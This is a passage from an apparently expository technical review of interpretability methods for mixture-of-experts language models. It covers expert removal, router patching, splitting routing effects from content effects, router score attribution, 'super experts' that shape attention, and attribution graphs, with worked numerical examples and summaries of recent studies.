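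Training the same model several times from different random starting points would show whether there is a reason these particular groups share an expert. If injuries and electronic components share one because they need similar processing, they should do so in more runs than other pairs of groups whose hidden states are equally far apart. If they share one only because they rarely occur in the same text, each group's partners should change from run to run, though groups that often occur together should still tend to go to different experts.

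## Intervening on experts and on the router

A researcher who removes an expert has to decide what takes its place, a choice that does not arise in a dense model. The other selected experts can keep their weights, they can split the missing weight among them, or the router can select a replacement. These options test different things and can give very different results.

### Ways to intervene on an MoE layer

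In the earlier example, a layer runs two of four experts, with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and weights set by Mixtral's rule. Suppose the first three experts would add 3, 1 and 2 to the logit difference at full weight. The router selects the first two with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer adds 2.46. The table shows what happens when we remove the highest-scoring expert.

| What happens to the rest | Remaining weights | Layer adds | Drop |
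|---|---|---|---|
| The other expert keeps its weight | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.19 |
| Weights rescaled to sum to one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Router selects a replacement | 0.62 and 0.38 | 1.38 | 1.08 |

Removing an expert while leaving the other experts' routing weights unchanged measures what it added in this run alongside the others. Rescaling those weights tests whether the other experts could have done the work by themselves. To make the router select a replacement, researchers usually set the removed expert's score to minus infinity before selection, which measures how well the model would do if that expert did not exist. An expert can add a lot and still be dispensable if its replacement adds nearly as much.

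Researchers can also leave every expert in place and change the routing or one expert's output.

| Intervention | Question |
|---|---|
| Forcing the selection of an expert | What would this expert add for a token that the router did not send to it? |
| Patching router scores from another run | Does it matter for the answer that the two runs route the token differently? |
| Patching one expert's output from another run | Does it matter that this expert contributes something different in the two runs? |

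Each of these interventions also requires a choice about the routers in later layers. With free routing, they recompute their scores from the altered hidden states, as they would in ordinary use, so the measured effect may include changes in which later experts process the tokens. With fixed routing, tokens keep the experts they had before the intervention. This isolates the altered vector's effect when the same experts process it, but the model may then be in a state that its own routers would not have produced.

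### Why small changes can have large effects

Top-$k$ selection makes the layer's output jump when the set of selected experts changes. Suppose the third expert in the example has a score of 0.99 instead of 0.5. An intervention that raises this score by 0.005 doesn't change the output, but one that raises it by 0.02 puts the third expert ahead of the second. The second expert's weight then falls from 0.27 to zero, and the third expert gets about the same weight. The logit difference changes by 0.27 × (2 − 1) = 0.27.

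The size of a jump depends on the experts' weights and on how different their outputs are, not on the size of the change that caused it. Halving a patch may therefore remove its whole effect, and doubling an ineffective one may change the answer. For the same reason, a result from a single prompt can arise only because two experts had nearly equal scores. It helps to test many prompts and report the routing margin for each.

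### Separating content from selection

When two runs differ in both the hidden state and the selected experts, a patch can mix the two differences. In the simplest case, a layer reads two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, from the hidden state and runs only expert A if $h_1$ is larger, or only expert B if $h_2$ is larger. Expert A adds $2h_1$ to the logit difference, and expert B adds $-h_2$.

In the clean run, $h = (3, 1)$, so expert A runs and adds 6. In the corrupted run, $h = (1, 2)$, so expert B runs and adds −2. Forcing the selection gives the two combinations that do not occur naturally, B with the clean $h$ and A with the corrupted $h$.

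| | B runs (as in the corrupted run) | A runs (as in the clean run) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted content, $h = (1, 2)$ | −2 | 2 |
| Clean content, $h = (3, 1)$ | −1 | 6 |

Relative to the corrupted run, changing only the content adds 1, changing only the selection adds 4, and changing both adds 8. The remaining 3 is an interaction, which arises because the increase in $h_1$ helps only if A runs.

Patching each expert's own contribution does not separate what the experts computed from what the router selected. An expert that does not run contributes zero, so A contributes 6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, while B contributes 0 and −2. Restoring A's clean contribution therefore adds 6 and restoring B's adds 2, which together account for the full difference of 8. But A's 6 consists of 2 for running at all, with the corrupted content, and 4 for receiving the clean content instead.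 B's 2 comes entirely from no longer running.

Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, give an exact split for real layers. With $g_e$ as the routing weight, zero for experts that do not run, and $m$ as the combined output of the routed experts, it is

$$m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}} = \underbrace{\sum_e \big(g_e^{\text{clean}} - g_e^{\text{corr}}\big)\,E_e(x_{\text{corr}})}_{\text{routing term}} + \underbrace{\sum_e g_e^{\text{clean}}\big(E_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - E_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big)}_{\text{content term}} .$$

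In the toy case, this gives 4 for routing and 4 for content, with the interaction counted in the content term. Measuring the effect of routing on the clean content is equally valid and gives 7 for routing and 1 for content. Both splits add up exactly to the total effect, so a claim that routing accounts for half of an effect is meaningless unless it states which split was used. Measuring the routing term also requires running some experts on hidden states that the router did not send to them.

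Caruzzo and colleagues ran seven models on medical and maths questions, with and without a worked example in the prompt. The routing term's length was 9–14% of the MoE layer output's length, but only 2–6% of the residual stream's. Qwen3-30B-A3B had one of the highest percentages relative to the MoE output and the lowest relative to the residual stream, because its MoE layers add comparatively short vectors. The size of a routing change is therefore a poor guide to how much of it reaches the rest of the network.

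In three of the models, Caruzzo and colleagues then added the recorded routing term at every MoE layer. This changed 3.1–4.0% of the model's top next tokens, less than half as many as the worked example itself changed. The routing term had only 1.5 to 2.1 times the effect of a random vector of the same length, compared with 5.6 to 80 times for the content term. Much of the routing term's effect therefore came from the kind of disturbance that a random vector also causes. However, they patched only the version of the split in which the content term includes the interaction.

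They also showed how intervening on one expert can change which others are selected. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gravity-16B-A3B, they removed the shared experts' output and left the routers unchanged. The routing term grew by 57% and 69%, because the runs with and without the worked example now had fewer selected experts in common.

### Tracing a fact to an expert

Lu and colleagues used expert patches to test whether one expert is responsible when an MoE layer restores a fact. Their facts come from CounterFact, which pairs each prompt with a true answer and a false one, such as Virginia and Milan for "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". For each model, they collected 256 facts on which it clearly preferred the true answer. They used half of these to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test that choice.

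The corrupted run has the same prompt, but with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject, in this case the name of the road. Lu and colleagues first copied the clean output of a whole MoE layer into the corrupted run at the last token, one layer at a time. They then took the layer that restored most of the logit difference and patched single experts in it. With $c_e$ as the expert's weighted output in a run, or zero if it did not run, they added

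$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{corrupted})$$

to the layer's output in the corrupted run. They considered only experts that ran on at least half of the facts used for the choice, so that none could win on one or two lucky prompts. For comparison, they patched other experts that the router had selected for the same prompt.

| Mean rise in logit difference on the 128 test facts | Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | Mixtral-8x7B, layer 19 |
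|---|---|---|
| Whole MoE layer | +0.901 | +0.457 |
| Chosen expert | +0.463 (expert 69) | +0.099 (expert 6) |
| Chosen expert minus other selected experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

Expert 69 in Qwen3 is the expert mentioned earlier that accounts for about half of its layer's mean effect (51.4%). A high routing weight or a long output vector does not fully explain its advantage. Its patch outperformed that of the selected expert with the closest routing weight by 0.459, and by 0.188 after Lu and colleagues scaled both patches to the same length. The patch also has to match the fact, since a patch taken from a different fact changed the logit difference by −0.032. Expert 69 ranked first in all 25 combinations of data split and selection threshold that they tried.

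The expert matters more for some facts than for others. Patching it raised the logit difference by an average of 1.39 for the place where someone worked, 1.24 for the region something is in and 1.07 for the country. For genres and the positions of sports players, the rise was at most 0.04. Each of these averages comes from only five to seven facts, and the effect for continents, which are also places, was only 0.29. Even so, the expert's role may be closer to recalling place names than to recalling facts in general.

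In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other expert that ran. Restoring the clean pair together added 0.461, but this had to be close to the effect of the whole layer, because the layer's output is the sum of its experts' outputs. Comparing the clean pair with other pairs is more informative. The clean pair beat random pairs from the layer by 0.303 on average, though this is a rather easy test because an expert that was active in neither run has a patch of zero. Among experts active in at least one of the two runs, the clean pair still beat the alternatives by 0.176.

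That last comparison was possible for only 70 of the 128 test facts, those on which the noise had changed the selected pair. So on more than half of the facts, the patches mix content with selection, as in the toy case. The same problem affects expert 69 in Qwen3. When it ran only in the clean run, its patch restores everything it added there, including what it would have added to any token routed to it. The 51.4% fairly measures how much the expert's contribution matters, but not how much depends on what it computes for this particular fact.

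Lu and colleagues assume that each run keeps its own selected experts at the patched layer, with no replacements or rescaled weights. The results therefore do not show what the model would do if expert 69 did not exist. They also patched only at the last token, so the results do not cover experts that process the subject earlier in the prompt. The two models differ in training data, tokeniser and retained facts as well as in their experts, so the results do not show that Qwen3's larger number of experts caused the contrast between the models.

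### Whether routing statistics predict an expert's effect

Searching for an expert by intervention takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if routing records already showed which experts matter. Developers who prune models to save memory often rely on such records to choose which experts to remove. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested four statistics: how often an expert runs, its activation norm, its mean routing weight when it runs, and the standard deviation of its activations.

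They examined five layers in each of three models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which gave 60 combinations of statistic and layer. For each combination, they sampled 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position they removed the selected expert with the highest value of the statistic and measured how much the loss on the next token rose, then did the same for the selected expert with the lowest value. If the statistic identifies important experts, the loss should usually rise more when the expert with the highest value is removed.

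No combination met the criterion, which required two statistical tests to agree after a correction for the number of tests. All effect sizes (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) were below 0.23. A number that is easy to record poorly predicted the effect of an intervention, as attention weights did in the 2019 dispute.

Engmann and colleagues report one exception, which concerns an expert's routing weight on the token in question instead of its average over the corpus. In OLMoE's last layer, removing the expert with the highest weight did more damage than removing the one with the lowest, with an effect size of 0.231. They treat this as proof that the experiment was sensitive enough to find a real effect. But only one of the two tests was significant at the corrected threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.0013 and p = 0.019), so the result would have counted as noise under the rule they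 applied to the 60 combinations. The effect is also barely larger than the largest among those 60 (0.222). The exception is plausible but not well established.

The result for the 60 combinations is also weaker than it first appears. With 200 positions, a measured effect had to reach about 0.22 to pass, so the experiment would have missed most smaller effects. The per-layer results suggest a small effect for the activation norm, which was positive in 14 of the 15 layers and averaged about 0.07. An effect of that size is of little use for choosing between two experts at one token.

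The result doesn't rule out using routing statistics for pruning. Both experts in each comparison ran on the token, whereas pruning removes an expert from every token. Suppose one expert runs on 20% of tokens and removing it raises the loss on each of those tokens by 0.01, while another runs on 2% of tokens and removing it raises the loss on each by 0.02. Removing the first expert raises the overall loss five times as much, even though it matters less each time it runs. How often an expert runs could therefore still predict the total effect of pruning it. Engmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to single tokens and to models with a lot of redundancy.

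They demonstrated this redundancy in OLMoE by removing several of the eight selected experts at once, starting with the highest routing weight. In the five layers they tested up to layer 9, removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by at most 0.083, which corresponds to a drop of about 8% in the probability of the right token. Pruning can succeed in such layers with almost any method of choosing experts, because nearly every choice is harmless.

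In the last layer, removing two experts raised the average loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. Even there, removing seven experts raised the loss by less than 0.02 for the median token, but by at least 2.6 for the worst-affected 5% of tokens. An average over ordinary text can therefore hide how much one behaviour depends on an expert. Expert 69 in Qwen3 might look dispensable in such an average, since the model rarely has to predict a place name.

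### Controlling experts in a small model

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, had much more success in predicting what an expert does, but in models designed for the purpose. These have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers with 1,024 tiny experts each. Every expert has rank 1, meaning that it reads the hidden state along one direction and writes along one other:

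$$E_e(x) = u_e\,\sigma(w_e \cdot x).$$

The expert can only add a longer or shorter version of the same vector $u_e$, so multiplying $u_e$ by the unembedding matrix shows which words the expert favours. One expert in the last layer, for example, favours "before", "after" and "prior". Ternovtsii and Bilak judged by inspection that about 15% of the experts have one clear topic like this, and 65% have a mixture.

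The router also differs from the usual kind. It maps each token to a position $p$ in a space of 64 dimensions, where every expert has a position $c_e$ of its own, and selects the experts closest in direction. To steer a token towards an expert, they moved it in that direction by replacing $p$ with

$$p' = \frac{p+\lambda c_e}{\lVert p+\lambda c_e\rVert}.$$

Across 44 prompts, steering towards an expert for words about time raised the total probability of these words by a median of 321%. On prompts that already favoured these words, the probability rose from 0.17 to 0.49. Rewriting the output vector of an expert for place names lowered the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on unrelated ones.

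Blocking single experts lowered the probability of words about time by 34% and of place names by 23%, but had almost no effect on number words or on connectives such as "moreover". The experts for number words and connectives were rarely selected on the test prompts. A correct label for what an expert writes therefore does not show that the model uses the expert on a given prompt. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this comparison is not very informative because a random choice from 1,024 will almost never hit an expert that runs. A comparison with another selected expert, as Lu and colleagues made, would have been a stricter test.

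Steering also affects more than the targeted expert, because moving a token changes its distance from every expert in the layer. In one test, steering towards the time expert alone raised the probability of time words by 567%. Also steering towards a place-name expert in the same layer cut this increase to 41%, whereas adding a number expert in a different layer instead cut it only to 513%.

These results are compatible with the audit. Ternovtsii and Bilak chose experts by what they write into the residual stream and measured the effect on matching words. Engmann and colleagues ranked experts by statistics that contain no information about meaning and measured the loss on whatever token came next. The model's size and its rank-1 experts probably matter as well. An expert in Mixtral or Qwen3 can write in many directions, so no single vector describes it. Ternovtsii and Bilak also steered models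 that use an ordinary linear router, which suggests that the unusual router mainly makes experts easier to find.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests another small design, which gives each expert its own coordinate of the layer's output so experts cannot overwrite one another. Adding the values of seven coordinates from the prompt "A right angle is 90" to "A rectangle has four" changed the predicted next word from "sides" to "degrees".

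### Removing experts for a language or a skill

In large models with ordinary experts, researchers have had more success with groups of experts than with single ones, especially for languages. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that run mostly on one of ten languages. They then gave the model maths problems in eight of the languages, each time blocking the router from selecting that language's experts, so that others took their place. The table shows averages over the eight languages.

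| Blocked experts | Correct answers | Responses in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early layers | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle layers | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late layers | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking experts in early layers mostly damaged understanding. In Swahili, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8%, and the model repeatedly misread the problems. Blocking experts in late layers had more effect on the language of the response. With the late French experts blocked, the share of responses to French problems that were consistently in French fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, yet accuracy rose slightly from 86.4% to 88.0%. Routing statistics alone could not have separated the roles of the early and late experts.

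Blocking the experts of other languages had little effect, lowering accuracy by at most 1.2 points on average, which is good evidence that the effects are specific to each language. The conclusion that middle layers work independently of language is less secure. These layers contain fewer experts tied to one language, so the intervention removed fewer experts there, and we should expect a smaller effect for that reason alone.

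Chen and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, raising the scores of middle-layer experts associated with English while the model solved problems in other languages. Accuracy in Swahili rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, but the average gain over six languages was only 1.9 points, and accuracy in Japanese and German did not improve.

A stricter test on a larger model found less separation. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and selects eight of 128 experts. Before removing any experts, they used routing records to choose six groups of 16, one each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, maths, code and general knowledge. They counted a group as a module if removing it damaged its own area clearly more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged every other area at most a third as much as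 its own.

Only the Arabic group passed every version of the test. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80, compared with 0.43 for English, the worst affected of the other languages. The Spanish group passed on one collection of texts but only just on another, where removing it also damaged Arabic. Removing the maths group did little harm elsewhere when judged by the probability of the right solution, but it damaged general reasoning almost as much as maths when judged by the number of correct answers. These last scores come from only 25 maths problems and 80 general questions.

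Salomone and colleagues' results support well their conclusion that claims about modules need more than one set of texts and more than one measure. The low number of modules is harder to interpret. They seem to have removed experts with the same 16 numbers at every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 30 in the next. If so, groups chosen separately for each layer, like those in the Qwen3 study, might be more selective. Their check on Qwen3 does not settle this, because they only compared which experts run on different kinds of text and did not remove any.

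### Routing and the checking of reasoning steps

Removing an expert can show that a model needs it, but not that the router's choice carries a particular piece of information. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) tested whether the router's choice carries information about the correctness of a reasoning step. They gave nine MoE models problems with partial solutions and asked whether the last step was correct. Each of the 290 pairs consisted of a correct partial solution and one whose first error was in the last step. They measured a model's preference for "incorrect" as the log-probability per token of "incorrect" minus that of "correct".

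Probes could tell correct from erroneous steps by the router scores in all eight models they were tried on, ranking an erroneous step above a correct one with a probability of 0.80 to 0.88. This is not very surprising, because the router computes its scores from hidden states. Du and colleagues then copied the router scores from one solution of a pair into the run on the other. Doing this in every MoE layer and for every token of the step moved the judgements of all nine models towards those for the solution the scores came from, and by more than random changes of the same size did.

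Swapping router scores between a correct and an erroneous solution can move the model's preference on each towards its value on the other, but this does not show that the router passes information about the step's correctness to later layers. Suppose the model's preference for "incorrect" is −2 on the correct solution and 2 on the erroneous one, and that any foreign router scores disrupt the model enough to halve its preference. The swap then changes the values to −1 and 1, each closer to the other solution's original value, even though the origin of the scores made no difference.

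To rule this out, Du and colleagues kept the solution under evaluation fixed and copied in router scores from either a correct or an erroneous step of a different problem. If the scores convey correctness, those from the erroneous step should push the judgement further towards "incorrect" than those from the correct step. Replacing the scores in one layer made no detectable difference in any of the nine models. When the scores were replaced in all layers, only gpt-oss-20b showed a clear difference (0.07), and one positive result among nine could be chance. In six models, the data rule out a difference larger than 15% of the effect of the original swap. The estimates for the other models are less precise, and Gemma 4 in particular might have a real effect that the experiment was too noisy to confirm.

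The same comparison did find a difference for hidden states. When Du and colleagues replaced the hidden state after one MoE layer at the last token of the step, states from erroneous steps pushed the judgement further towards "incorrect" in eight of the nine models. In OLMoE, much of this difference came from the wording of the steps. Replacing only the experts' output at that layer gave a clear difference in five models. Information about correctness therefore reaches the judgement through hidden states and, in some models, through what the experts add to them, but there is little sign that it depends on which experts the router selects. This does not show that routing is unimportant, because replacing a hidden state also replaces everything that attention and earlier experts contributed to it.

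## How representations, attention and routing affect one another

Hidden states, attention patterns and expert selections are stages of one calculation. The architecture determines their order, but not how strongly each affects the next.

### The causal order within and across layers

In layer $l$, the order is

$$x^{(l)} \;\rightarrow\; A^{(l)} \;\rightarrow\; a^{(l)} \;\rightarrow\; s^{(l)} \;\rightarrow\; m^{(l)} \;\rightarrow\; x^{(l+1)}.$$

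The hidden states $x^{(l)}$ entering the layer determine the queries and keys, and so the attention pattern $A$. The pattern and the values determine the attention output $a$. The router computes its scores $s$ from the hidden state with $a$ added, and the selected experts produce the output $m$. Adding $m$ to that same hidden state gives the input to the next layer, which repeats these steps. The residual stream also carries $x^{(l)}$ past each step, so the router's input contains much more than $a$.

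The router at one token takes only that token's hidden state as input, so information from the rest of the text can reach it only through attention. An expert's output stays at its own token until an attention head in a later layer copies it elsewhere. The table shows where a change at position $j$ can first have an effect.

| Changed at position $j$ in layer $l$ | Attention can first change in | Routing can first change in |
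|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the layer | layer $l$, at $j$ and later positions | layer $l$, at $j$ and later positions |
| One head's attention pattern | layer $l+1$, at $j$ and later positions | layer $l$, at $j$ only |
| Selected experts | layer $l+1$, at $j$ and later positions | layer $l+1$, at $j$ and later positions |

The order of computation rules out some explanations without an experiment. If an expert tends to run when a head in the same layer attends to "France", the expert can't have caused the head to attend to it, because the head runs first. If the head is one layer later, the expert could have.

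### Why agreement between the records counts for less

Attention, representation and routing observations give weaker evidence for an explanation when one leads to another than when they are independent. Suppose a head at the last token attends to "France", a probe then finds the country in the hidden state there, and an expert that often handles place names runs. Suppose also that each observation is four times as likely if the model uses the country to find the capital as if it doesn't. If the observations are independent, together they turn even odds into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. But if the head's attention put the country into the hidden state, and the country led the router to the expert, we would expect the second and third observations after the first, whether or not the model uses the country for its answer. The odds are then still 4 to 1. Real cases will usually fall somewhere in between.

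An unintended difference between prompts can also affect all three records. If the prompt about Italy is longer than the one about France, the hidden states, attention patterns and selected experts may all differ between the two runs because of the length rather than the country.

Someone who has the weights and the hidden states entering a layer can calculate the layer's attention patterns and expert selections. Attention and routing records therefore add no new facts about the run, but they show which information in a hidden state affected the next step. It would be hard to tell from the next hidden state which positions a head read from or which experts ran, because that state adds their outputs together.

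Disagreement between the records can be more useful than agreement. If a probe separates France from Italy but the router gives every expert the same score for both, the difference between the countries has no effect on routing at that layer. Agreement can mislead. In Du and colleagues' experiments, probes could decode a reasoning step's correctness from router scores, but those scores seemed to pass little of that information on to the model's judgement.

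### Splitting a router score into parts

To find out why the router selected an expert, one can trace its score back to the components that wrote the router's input. Li and colleagues do this with the additive form of the residual stream. Before normalisation, the router's input in layer $l$ is

$$z = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k\le l} a^{(k)} + \sum_{k<l} m^{(k)},$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the token embedding. The attention sum includes the current layer and the expert sum does not, because the current layer's experts have yet to run.

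The models they studied use RMS normalisation. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, $\rho$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number from a vector $\gamma$. With $r_e$ as the expert's row in the router matrix, the score is

$$s_e = r_e\cdot\frac{\gamma\odot z}{\rho} = \sum_c \frac{r_e\cdot(\gamma\odot c)}{\rho},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $c$ runs over all the vectors in $z$. Each term is one component's part of the score. An attention output is a sum over heads and source positions, and an MoE output is a sum over selected experts, so one can divide the parts further. A part might then be what head 3 in layer 5 copied from "France", or what expert 9 added in layer 1.

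Suppose a layer runs one expert, and two experts compete for a token:

| Part of the score | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Attention heads | 1.1 | 0.2 | +0.9 |
| Earlier experts | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.1 | +0.3 |
| Total without attention | 1.3 | 1.9 | −0.6 |

Expert 1 runs, but without the attention part expert 2 would. Removing either of the other parts would leave expert 1 ahead.

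The sum is exact for the recorded run, but $\rho$ depends on the whole vector and would change if the attention part were removed. This would not change which expert is chosen, because a new $\rho$ multiplies all the scores by the same positive number and leaves their order unchanged. If the new $\rho$ raised both scores by a quarter, to 1.6 and 2.4, expert 2 would still run. The routing weights would change, though, and so might the selection in models that add a load-balancing bias to the scores.

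A component that adds the same amount to every expert's score has no effect on the selection. Li and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across all the experts in a layer. In the example, the variance is 0.04 for the embedding, 0.20 for attention and 0.01 for the earlier experts. The earlier experts contribute the most to the two scores, 2.0 out of 4.5, but hardly affect the choice.

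### What influences the router in four models

Li and colleagues applied this to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, using the first 32 tokens of up to 5,000 web texts. They report the first token separately because its scores follow a different pattern.

The token embedding strongly influences the first two MoE layers of OLMoE, but this influence fades quickly with depth. The components that come from embeddings also cluster by part of speech, with most function words in separate groups. This might explain why some researchers found that experts specialise in particular tokens or in syntax, especially in early layers.

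MoE layer outputs usually influence later routers more than attention layer outputs do. In OLMoE, the exception is the first four layers, where attention has more influence. An attention layer's output mostly affects the router in its own layer, and its influence decreases in later layers.

A few experts influence routing many layers later. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 have most of their influence several layers later, and the influence of expert 30 in layer 2 grows until the last layer. In Qwen3, expert 92 in layer 2 strongly influences all later layers, while expert 68 in layer 1 mainly affects the next layer. A long output vector is not enough to produce this influence. Li and colleagues found that layers with long outputs do not necessarily have a high variance, because the vector also has to point in a direction that the routers distinguish.

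Li and colleagues also looked in OLMoE for heads like those GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence with the indirect object. They found similar heads, including some that attend to the right name and copy it to the last token. What these heads copy from the name influences the last router more than what inactive heads copy. Attention can therefore both bring a name to the last token and affect the choice of expert there. Li and colleagues did not test whether this effect on expert choice matters for the answer.

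All these results come from short texts. The pattern was nearly the same for a collection of maths problems in English, but it might differ in longer contexts, where there are many more tokens to attend to.

### When a share of a score is an effect

The variance covers all the experts in a layer, but the selection depends only on the order of those near the cut-off. A component that changes only the scores of the lowest-ranked experts can have a high variance without affecting which experts are selected. Components can also cancel each other. In the example, the three variances add up to 0.25, but the variance of the total scores is 0.02 because attention raises one expert's score relative to the other's and the remaining components do the opposite. Removing a component would also change what later components write, and a split of one recorded run doesn't include that change.

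In a small causal test on OLMoE, Li and colleagues took each expert in layer 1 in turn and set its contribution to the later router scores to zero. They counted how many places the eight selected experts moved in the ranking at layers 5, 10 and 15. Expert 9 had by far the largest effect. Across the layer 1 experts, the rank correlation between variance and movement was between 0.58 and 0.71, so variance is a reasonable way to choose which experts to test. Movement is an imperfect measure of routing changes, since an expert that drops from first to third place still runs.

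In a second test, removing expert 9's whole output, instead of just its part of the scores, eliminated the long-range influence of both layer 1 and layer 4. Expert 9 must therefore affect later routing partly by causing expert 14 to run in layer 4, but the split assigns that influence to expert 14 alone.

Li and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that the two experts depend on each other, because removing expert 14's output left only a faint influence of layer 1. Layer 1 has already written its output before layer 4 runs, so only $\rho$ can have changed in the formula. A larger $\rho$ shrinks the parts from all the components before layer 4 by the same factor, so the faint influence does not show that expert 9 depends on expert 14 to favour the experts it does.

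*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes a way to recognise large contributions that have little to do with the task. The paper uses a similar split to trace answers back through dense models. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, components in layer 0 got a lot of credit on every prompt, even when the sentence contained three different names and so had no repetition to detect. On these three-name prompts, the known circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often than on the normal prompts.

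The same comparison would be easy to run on router scores. If an attention head contributes as much to an expert's score on "The capital of France is" as on an unrelated sentence, its contribution probably acts like a constant preference for that expert. Contributions that change with the task are better candidates for patching, which is still needed to test whether they have a causal effect.

### How a few experts affect attention

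Experts can also affect attention, and in some models a few experts affect it at almost every later token. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts with extremely large output values in the layers where such values first appear in the hidden states. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, only three of 6,144 experts met their criteria. Layers 1, 2 and 3 each contain one of them, numbered 68, 92 and 82 respectively. The largest output values of these three ranged from 430 to 744, compared with 63.5 for the next-highest expert.

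Su and colleagues describe a chain that begins when the router gives these experts exceptionally high scores at the first token. The experts' outputs then contain a few extremely large values, which the residual stream carries through nearly all later layers. Heads in those layers put most of their attention on the first token, which becomes their default target when they have nothing to copy.

To test the experts' importance, they skipped these experts whenever the router selected them. As a control, they skipped the same number of random experts, either from anywhere in the model or from the same layers, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

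| Model | Super experts | Perplexity: original | Random experts from the same layers removed | Super experts removed | GSM8K: original | Super experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 8.70 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 6.31 | 6.32 | 10.75 | 37.8% | 9.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 3.84 | 3.85 | 6.23 | 57.3% | 24.3% |

The damage was worse when models had to write out long solutions. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3 fell from 80% to 0% on a set of competition problems, and on another set it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Removing ten experts from DeepSeek-R1 cut its average score on five benchmarks from 75.6% to 1.8%. Its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so an average over ordinary text again understated the harm.

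The experiments support the first half of the chain well. In Qwen3, removing all three experts eliminated the enormous values from the hidden states, and removing the experts in one layer eliminated that layer's contribution. Attention to the first token then fell by around 90% in most layers.

These results don't show that losing the default target causes the model to fail. Removing the experts changes both the attention patterns and the hidden states that every later layer reads, and either change could cause the failure. The random controls don't separate the two, because a random expert rarely has an unusually large output at the first token. A more direct test would remove the experts and then restore the original attention patterns. If accuracy returned, the attention patterns would be the mediator. One could also skip the experts only at the first token, to check that the failure doesn't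 come from losing their outputs at other tokens.

Some of these experts also affect routing. Li and colleagues found that one of the three, expert 92 in layer 2 of Qwen3, has a persistent influence on later routers. But the two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked only 55th and 7th in their layers by influence on the next router. These ranks may be poor evidence of what the experts do at the first token, because Li and colleagues leave that token out of their main averages.

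In *Attention-Aware Routing*, Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (September 2026) used a less destructive intervention. They gave OLMoE's routers a second input, a summary of how the current token had distributed its attention over the previous 20 tokens, and trained only the routing parameters. When they changed the routers from layer 9 onwards, attention heads from layer 10 onwards put more weight on the first token.

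Layer 9's attention acts before its router, so the effect had to begin one layer later. The main finding is the stronger preference for the first token. The attention matrices did not change, so the altered choice and weighting of experts must have caused it. Accuracy on GSM8K was also higher, at 54.6% compared with 52.0% after ordinary training of the routers. Kosmopoulou and colleagues suggest that the change in attention may explain the gain, but they did not test this.

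These results make it risky to record routing only at the token where the model answers. In "The capital of France is", an expert that runs only at "The" can change what every head at "is" attends to. Removing that expert may stop the model from answering "Paris", but this would not be evidence that the expert stores any information about capitals.

### How attribution graphs are built

An attribution graph shows many contributions of this kind together for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one as follows.

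1. They describe the feed-forward layers with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. Error nodes stand for whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so that the final result matches the original model exactly on this prompt.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. A feature's input, before its activation function, is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
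3. They calculate an edge between each pair of connected nodes. If the source feature has activation $f_s$, its edge to target $t$ is $f_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the heads' value and output matrices.
4. They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the behaviour explained.
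5. They strengthen or suppress features in the original model to see whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) provide an open-source version, *circuit-tracer*, which they have tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It can also explain a difference between two logits, such as why a model gives "Paris" a higher logit than "Rome".

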